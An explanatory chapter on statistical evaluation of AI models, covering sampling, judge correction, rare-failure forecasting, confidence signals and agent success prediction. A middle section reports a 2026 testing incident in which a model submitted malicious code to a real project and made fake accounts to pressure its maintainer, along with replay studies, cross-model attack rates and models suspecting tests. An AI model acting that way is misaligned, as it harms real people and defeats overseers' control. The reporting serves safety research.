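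Repeated testing produces good results by luck. If a team tests 20 versions of a model on 400 cases each, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%, the best one will score about 93% on average. Luck also inflates results, though more slowly, when a team checks them after every batch and stops once they look good. To guard against this, the team can measure the chosen version again on fresh cases, or divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold algorithm does.

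### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample tells a team little about small groups. At the invented hospital, 400 randomly chosen patients would include about 20 of the dialysis patients for whom the model is right only 60% of the time, so the accuracy for that group would have a margin of error of 21 points. In stratified sampling, the team decides how many cases to draw from each group, then weights the groups by their true shares:

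overall accuracy = 0.95 × (accuracy for others) + 0.05 × (accuracy for dialysis patients).

With 300 ordinary patients and 100 on dialysis, the margin for the dialysis group falls to 10 points, while the margin for the overall figure stays at 2.7 points, the same as with a random sample. If the team cared only about the overall figure, it should sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results, which means 38 dialysis patients out of 400.

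Teams can also estimate a model's score on a large benchmark by testing it on a small subset. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) chose items by the skills they require. Using 0.25% of the items in a set of six benchmarks, they predicted models' scores on the full set with an average error of 3.2 points. Some other methods choose items by how earlier models did on them, which assumes that new models will fail where earlier ones did. Both approaches predict the benchmark score, so any flaws in the benchmark also affect the prediction.

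Active testing directs labels towards cases that are likely to be informative, usually those where an error is plausible, then reweights the results to remove the bias. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them with low confidence. The team labels 100 of the low-confidence outputs and 100 of the others, and finds 40 errors and 2 errors. The raw error rate of 21% is far too high, because the team went looking for errors. Each labelled low-confidence output stands for 10 outputs and each of the others for 90, so the corrected estimate is

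(40 × 10 + 2 × 90)/10,000 = 5.8%.

The margin of error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for 200 outputs chosen at random.

In the full version, each of the *N* outputs has its own probability of being labelled next, and the team updates these probabilities as labels come in. If output *i* is selected with probability *q*ᵢ, its result gets the weight 1/(*Nq*ᵢ). The average of the weighted results is then an unbiased estimate, whatever the probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

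But poorly chosen sampling probabilities make the estimate noisy. If the team had labelled 190 low-confidence outputs and only 10 others, each of those 10 would represent 900 outputs, and the margin of error would be about 8 points, much worse than with random sampling. If the team never labels confident outputs, weighting can't correct for the missing confident errors, which are the silent failures it most needs to find. A safe design therefore reserves part of the labelling budget for confident outputs.

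### Correcting an automatic judge

Language models can grade outputs far more cheaply than people can, but they make mistakes (which also distort comparisons of uncertainty methods). Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic grades with a few human ones. Let *f* be the judge's grade and *y* the human grade, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is the judge's average over all *N* outputs minus its average error on the *n* outputs that people also graded:

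estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ).

Suppose the judge marks 85% of 10,000 outputs correct. People check a random 200 of these outputs and find 14 that the judge wrongly passed and 4 that it wrongly failed. In this sample, the judge overstates accuracy by (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

Both samples contribute to the uncertainty. The judge's average has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15/10,000, or about 0.00001. The differences between the judge and the human graders have a variance of 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875, so their average has a variance of 0.0875/200, or about 0.00044. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. The judge's grades alone would have given 85% ± 0.7, which is narrower but centered on the wrong value. The 200 human grades alone would have given 80% ± 5.5. Adding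 the judge's grades reduces the uncertainty about as much as collecting 155 more human grades would.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks, so grading another 100,000 outputs automatically would hardly help. A judge that often disagrees with people can even make the estimate less precise. With 25 wrong passes and 15 wrong fails, the correction would still be 5 points, but the margin of error would be 6.2 points, wider than with the human grades alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's grades by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, using a lower number for a less accurate judge.

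The outputs that people check must be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, or the team must reweight them as in active testing. Otherwise, a correction measured on, say, English answers may be wrong for Swahili ones.

### Experiments that find the cause

A test estimates how often a system fails. To find out why it fails, the team has to intervene by changing a suspected cause and keeping everything else the same. Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual stress tests do this for features that a causal graph marks as irrelevant. The team can also intervene on prompts, tools, task length or anything else it can set.

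Changing one factor at a time is easy to interpret but can miss causes that act together. Imagine an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file. The team suspects long conversations and misleading error messages, and runs every combination 100 times:

| | Clear error messages | Misleading error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 2% fail | 5% fail |
| Long conversation | 4% fail | 30% fail |

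If the team started from the top left and changed one factor at a time, it would find increases of 2 and 3 points and might dismiss both. A factorial design tests every combination, so it would also show that changing both factors together adds 28 points, 23 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Factorial designs also make better use of runs. With three factors and 400 runs, changing one factor at a time compares 100 runs with 100 for each factor. Testing all eight combinations compares 200 with 200, because every run counts toward the comparison for every factor. The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so with ten factors a team would test only a selected fraction of the 1,024 and could not tell some joint effects apart.

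The team should also randomize which runs get which setting. If all the runs with misleading messages happened on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model that morning, the update could explain the difference. Random assignment balances such influences on average, including the ones nobody thought of.

After a failure, the team can replay the case by restoring the system to the moment before the failure, changing one thing and letting it continue. Language models' output is partly random, so one replay proves little and the team has to run each version many times.

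### Replaying the July 2026 security incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used replays to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, Wilson interval 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

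In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may have attacked only because it mistakenly believed that the maintainer was simulated. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers produced one covering the history up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's actions. They ran 25 replays at each of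 nine levels of clarification.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. In a second branch of the experiment, the researchers stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four or more clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. The clarifications changed the model's answers, so they were not too obscure to convey anything.

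When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop, although the true attack rate could be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The test doesn't show whether the prohibition would have worked without the clarifications, but a factorial design that tested all four combinations of the two would.

The replays are strong evidence against the idea that the model continued the attack because it lacked information about the maintainer. They are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen, because all 225 runs of Mythos 5 repeat a single incident from a point where the model was already about to attack. The model also worked from an edited summary instead of its original history, and its surroundings were simulated. The replays don't identify what in the model's training produced the behaviour.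 Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that allowed the model to finish its task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. By the rule above, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. Those 300 runs were three runs of each scenario, so if runs of the same scenario always turned out alike, the limit would be 3%.

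Three other features of the results show how a low failure rate can mislead:

- In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text before the planned end, so some runs that look harmless may only have been cut short.
- When GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Its rate of 0% might rise wherever attacking is easier.
- Newer Anthropic models attacked less but suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

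GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs, so the model might behave better, or at least differently, with real results. The researchers therefore left it out of the main replay results. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because in the July incident the model also dismissed real people as simulated.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

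A deployed language model may answer billions of queries a day, while a test might use a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict failures at the scale of deployment from a test of that size. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced the bad behaviour, so it usually finds no instances of a rare failure. The paper's method instead estimates the probability *p* that a query produces the behaviour, either by sampling many answers to the same query or by calculating *p* from the model's output probabilities. A query with a *p* of 1 in 10,000 and one with a *p* of 1 in a billion would both pass an ordinary test, but they indicate very different risks.

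The forecast extrapolates from the most dangerous queries, those with the highest *p*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) increases linearly with ln *n* once *n* is large. The method fits that line to the ten highest values of *p* in the test and extends it to larger *n*.

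Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴. As *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will fall to about 2.7 when *n* is 10,000 and 1.8 when *n* is 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have a *p* of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, even though running each test query once would probably have shown no failures.

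Many slightly risky queries can matter as much as one very risky query. If each query *i* independently has probability *p*ᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ). For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

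Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but only approximates the harm. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, and its forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The experiments on misaligned actions, such as seeking power, used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently as an agent than its answers suggest.

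The fit depends on only ten values, so another sample of test queries could give a noticeably different forecast. The largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, far less than the jump from a typical test to billions of queries. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. Deliberately searching for queries that cause a failure partly addresses this problem, but it can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss common ones of a kind nobody searched for.

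### From benchmarks to silent trials

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which test cases were drawn from a population, but not for differences between that population and real use. Suppose a benchmark for a homework assistant has 1,000 questions, 80% typed and 20% photographed, and the assistant gets 95% of the typed ones and 60% of the photographed ones right. Its score is 88%, with a margin of error of 2 points. If 60% of real questions are photographs, its accuracy in use will be 74%.

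Reweighting the groups, as with any covariate shift, would fix this example. But benchmark builders often remove blurred photographs, incomplete records and questions without a clear answer, and reweighting can't make up for cases that are missing from the benchmark.

In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, the model runs on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. The invented hospital could have its model score every admission for some months while doctors decide as usual, then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. This tests the model on the patients who arrive at the hospital, with the missing values and late laboratory results that don't appear in a cleaned dataset. Because the scores don't influence treatment, they can't harm patients or change the outcomes used to judge the model.

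The rules on sample size still apply, and a trial usually has to run until it has enough serious cases. If 10% of patients need intensive care, 1,000 admissions yield about 100 such patients. If the model identifies 80 of them, the margin of error on that 80% rate is 8 percentage points.

Because doctors don't see the model's warnings in a silent trial, it can't measure how often they would ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones. Current practice also affects the outcomes. When a doctor treats a patient early and prevents a collapse, the model's warning looks like a false alarm. To learn whether the model improves care, the hospital would need a further trial, with some wards randomly assigned to see the scores.

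Agents are harder to test silently, since each action changes what happens next. A team can record the action an agent proposes and compare it with what the employee did, but once the two differ, the team can't tell from the real case where the agent's choice would have led. The team can restart the agent from the employee's next step, which tests single decisions under real conditions. Or it can continue in a simulator, which tests whole tasks but raises the same doubts about realism as the AISI replays.

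## Judging when a language model's answer is wrong

A language model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of classes whose top probability could serve as a confidence score. It builds each answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the text. The probability of a complete answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these steps:

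p(*y*|*x*) = Πₜ p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The probability a language model assigns to a string is the probability that it writes exactly that string, which is different from the probability that the string is true. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Suppose a model writes "10 cents" with a probability of 40%, "$0.10" with 35% and "The ball costs 10 cents" with 15%. No single string has a probability above 40%, yet the model gives the same wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

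Longer answers also get lower probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 95% to every token it writes, a five-token answer has a probability of 77% and a twenty-token answer 36%, even if both state the same fact.

### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the source that takes the least computation. Developers can remove the effect of length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95% for both answers above. But this gives filler words the same weight as the token that states the fact, such as the year in "The bridge opened in 1932". Developers can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True", a score called P(True).

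A model can also state its confidence in words, for example as "90%". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 100 trivia questions with two model families. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though these figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. When the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning, the stated confidence in the same answers changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of decisions at an 80% threshold changed.

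Agreement among sampled answers is a third source. Because the model selects tokens partly at random, asking the same question several times can give different answers, and disagreement suggests the model's uncertainty is high. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods based on agreement did best overall, but results varied with the task and whether the model generated reasoning before answering. In Meyer and colleagues' test, however, agreement did much worse than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. They drew only three extra answers per question, so many right and wrong answers probably had the same score.

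The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. A probe is usually linear, so it learns only one weight for each activation, but training it requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

| Source | What it requires | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none, or one short query for P(True) |
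| Stated confidence | Only the text | A few tokens |
| Agreement | Only the text, and a way to compare meanings | Several more answers |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | Almost none |

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning rather than wording. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. A common test for whether two answers belong together is whether each implies the other. The system then calculates the entropy from each group's share of the answers.

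Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and ten samples contain seven answers that mean 1932, two that mean 1923 and one that means 1930. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.16 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if they all had different meanings. If the system compared exact strings instead, ten differently worded samples would have an entropy of 3.32 bits even if all of them gave the year as 1932.

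The estimate depends on the grouping and on the number of samples. "1932" implies "the early 1930s", but not the reverse, so the test puts them in separate groups although both are correct. With only ten samples, an answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing at all.

### Repeated errors and ambiguous questions

If all ten samples give 10 cents as the price of the ball, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when they all give the right answer. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the extra samples all agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. An ensemble also misses mistakes that all its members share, and here every sample comes from the same network. Drawing more samples can't reveal such an error, because the model's answers agree.

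Ambiguous questions cause false alarms. Suppose someone asks for the population of Georgia, and five samples give the figure for the country and five the figure for the US state. The entropy is 1 bit, close to the value in the bridge example, but every answer is correct under one reading. Asking which place the user means would be useful here, but the entropy alone doesn't show whether to ask or to withhold the answer. Open-ended requests also cause false alarms, because two good stories on the same theme have different meanings.

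### Where uncertainty appears inside a model

A language model might show signs of uncertainty internally even when its answers agree. Each layer of the model adds updates to a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes four places to look for uncertainty: the separate updates, the hidden state they add up to, the token probabilities computed from that state, and the meanings of the resulting text.

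Each stage is computed from the one before and can lose information. For example, adding the updates together hides which part of the network made them, and grouping answers by meaning hides differences in wording. This can help if the lost information is irrelevant. In one of Liang and colleagues' illustrations, a small model answers an opinion question by phrasing one view in many ways. The token probabilities are spread out, which looks like uncertainty, but the answers mean the same thing. In another, the model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

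These two examples show that hidden states can reveal errors that aren't apparent from the answers, but not how often they do. Hidden states contain more information than the text, but finding the relevant part usually takes labelled examples, and what a probe learns from them may not hold for other questions.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what a model learns when it is trained to estimate its own accuracy. They used ten fairly small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model, with a linear probe attached, to predict that probability before answering. The test questions came from categories absent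 from the training data.

Before training, the confidence that the models expressed in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Both the training and the measure of confidence changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The researchers then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only output consistency, which they define as

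1 − H/log *M*,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the *M* options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its output consistency is 88%. A useful confidence score would be low here, and one that followed consistency would be high.

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, and one model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the same base model was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was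 often lower.

The confidence of models trained on arithmetic likewise followed consistency when the researchers tested them on science and medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency. Training therefore seems to give a model a general signal of how concentrated its answers are, plus an ability to recognize its errors on familiar questions. Only that ability exposes repeated errors, so developers need training questions close to those that users will ask. The study didn't test large models, free text or answers with written reasoning, where the pattern may differ.

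### Signals of code correctness in a new programming language

Probes can also fail when the type of task stays the same but the format changes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. The researchers ran the programs on tests to find out which verdicts were right. They then trained probes to predict whether a verdict was right in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and evaluated them in the other two.

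They compared an ordinary probe with one based on causal interventions. To build the causal probe, they copied part of the model's hidden state from one program's evaluation into another's and checked whether the verdict changed to match. This identified a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, and the causal probe reads only that part. These are the AUROCs for separating right verdicts from wrong ones:

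| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Causal probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The verdict's probability was a weak signal, but changing the language hardly affected it. For Qwen3-Coder, the causal probe kept most of its advantage, beating the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, no causal method had a significant lead.

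The benefit disappeared when the researchers made a bigger change, training Qwen3-Coder's probes on competition puzzles and testing them on practical tasks that use software libraries. Every trained method for judging verdicts fell to an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, while the verdict's probability scored 0.55. Even when only the language changed, the probes mainly identified problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. Their AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was only about 0.62 among programs written for the same problem, so they are better suited to deciding which problems need testing than to choosing between candidate programs.

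The gpt-oss results also show a limit of the causal method. In some layers, copying the six-dimensional part produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on that part performed close to chance in a new language. This can happen because the intervention identifies what causes a verdict, and the same mechanism can produce both right and wrong verdicts.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

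A confidence score is of little use if training pushes the model to answer even when its confidence is low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common benchmarks encourage such guessing, which leads to hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average and never scores worse than abstaining.

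A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering earns

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50%, 3 points above 75% and 9 points above 90%. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

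Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first guesses and gets 8 right, while the second declines to answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives the first model 68 points and the second 60. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first model's 32 errors lower its score to 36, below the second model's 60.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), even WildBench's scoring guide appears to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

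The review shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. Some errors have another cause. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that even with error-free training data, a model that predicts text well will generate some false statements. For arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, the rate of false statements is close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the data. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, so the theorem is compatible with the argument about grading.

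A more serious objection is that a penalty changes when a model should answer but not how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives a wrong option 97% probability will still answer under any of the penalties above. The best penalty also depends on the use. Someone collecting ideas may want a guess that is right 30% of the time, while a doctor checking a dose would not. Both points are reasons to report results under several penalties, but not to set the penalty to zero.

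### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Its net score adds 1 for each right answer, subtracts 1 for each wrong one, and scales the result from −100 to 100. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

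The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figures for OpenAI's models, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers October's releases. Together with the benchmark's own page, they give these rates for autumn 2026:

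| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. It must answer about 12% incorrectly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right.

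Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a hypothetical cautious model is right on 40% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that it answers 4% of the remaining questions wrongly, or 2.4% of the total. On 100 questions, with one point for each right answer and a one-point penalty for each wrong one, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model about 38. If the penalty is nine points, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and the cautious model about 18.

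The rate can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the drop came from the newer model giving a wrong answer less often when it could not give a correct one. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable with these figures, because in October the firm removed questions from the benchmark that had become too easy.

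### How automatic judges distort comparisons

To compare confidence scores, researchers need to know which answers are right, and for free text they usually use an automatic judge to decide. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic judges to decide correctness, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human judgments. Some judges were other language models, while others counted the words an answer shared with a reference. A judge that requires an exact match would reject "$0.05" when the reference is "5 cents".

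Random mistakes by the judge make good methods look worse. Suppose a confidence score ranks all 100 right answers above all 100 wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. If the judge mislabels a random 20 of each, the measured AUROC falls to 0.80. A useless score stays at 0.5, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3.

A judge's mistakes can even reverse a ranking of confidence scores if they correlate with one of the scores. For example, a judge that tends to wrongly reject long answers will make string probability look better than it is, because long answers have low probabilities.

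Ilia and Aziz measured these effects by comparing automatic judgements with human ones, using 300 questions, four small models and seven confidence methods. For Qwen 7B on trivia questions, human judgements ranked a method based on agreement among samples first and the entropy of the output strings last. The least accurate judges nearly reversed this ranking, giving the agreement method an average rank of 6.3 and entropy 1.3, while good judges gave them 1.5 and 6.0. A judge's overall accuracy only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, so the researchers recommend checking directly how the judge affects the comparison of methods. A team could do this by having people label a random subset of answers and seeing whether the ranking changes.

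### Benchmarks with exactly known uncertainty

Even a perfect judge can determine only whether an answer was right, and a single outcome can't show whether a stated probability of 70% was correct. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the cases. They specify the probability of every combination of facts and a fixed rule that determines the outcome from those facts. A written memo then reveals only some of the facts. They can calculate the exact probability of each outcome by adding up the probabilities of the hidden facts that fit the memo.

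One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to new loans. Its exact probability of defaulting within a year is 12.3%. If a model estimates 30%, its expected log score is 0.09 worse than the best possible. This difference, called the KL divergence, is zero only when the estimate is correct. It compares the probabilities directly, so chance variation in the outcomes doesn't affect it.

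Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 labelled memos each and asked for probabilities in three simulated settings. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate at predicting whether a journal would accept a paper. Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate at predicting loan defaults and at judging whether an AI system had hidden a secret in a file name. Most of the models with the best accuracy for their price were decision models, which developers build for such judgements.

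Known probabilities also help to check the calibration metrics themselves. As with ECE, estimates of calibration error across subgroups were positive even for the exact probabilities, because observed frequencies differ from them by chance. The benchmark can also expose cheating. If an outcome has a probability of 86%, no method without access to the answers can predict it correctly more than 86% of the time on average, so an agent that scores 100% across many such cases has probably found the answers.

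The memos test how well a model learns the odds in an invented world from a few examples. They don't test whether it can tell which claims it learned in training are wrong, such as the claim that the ball costs 10 cents.

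## Predicting whether an AI agent will complete a task

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reacting to what they return. It may take dozens of steps to produce a result, and some of those steps may send a message or delete a file. A prediction before the run can keep people from assigning tasks the agent will fail. A prediction during the run can save time and prevent damage, and one at the end can help a user decide whether to accept the result.

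### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another system will succeed at a particular task. The system's average benchmark score can't do this, because it gives every task the same chance of success.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors from ratings of what each task demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person, which matters because small risks of failure add up over a longer task.

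GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people agreed on. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items. They define a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it usually succeeds at level 3 and fails at level 5.

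Suppose a model has the abilities in the first row below, and a user is considering two tasks:

| | Logical reasoning | Natural-science knowledge | Understanding other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Demands of checking a chemistry calculation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Demands of settling a dispute between colleagues | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The model's abilities exceed every demand of the chemistry task, so it will probably succeed. It will probably fail to settle the dispute, because that task demands a better understanding of people than the model's profile shows. A model with that understanding might do better, but stronger logical reasoning alone would not help.

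This comparison doesn't give a probability when several demands are close to the model's limits. The researchers therefore trained a random forest for each language model to predict success from the 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing the answer. On items like those in their training data, the random forests averaged an AUROC of 0.84. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well but took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. A predictor based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, reached 0.81.

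The demand levels were more useful on unfamiliar material. On tasks held out of training, their AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.74 for the embeddings, and their calibration error was less than half that of either alternative. On new benchmarks, their AUROC fell to 0.75, and that of the other two assessors fell much more. The drop was largest for models that reason at length before answering, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of items hard enough for those models to fail.

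These results come from text questions, few of which required a model to act in a changing environment. The description of an agent's task may not reveal what makes the task hard. For example, cancelling a booking may look easy, but the airline's website might reject the password. Demand profiles are a good way to screen out tasks clearly beyond an agent, but researchers still need to test how well the profiles predict the outcomes of long runs.

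### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Once a run has started, the agent's own behaviour provides more evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classifies research on this evidence by where the uncertainty comes from, by how a method estimates it, and by the stage of the agent's work at which it arises, such as planning, tool use or memory. The source matters because some uncertainty comes from outside the model. If a search engine returns an outdated page, asking the agent how sure it is may not reveal the problem.

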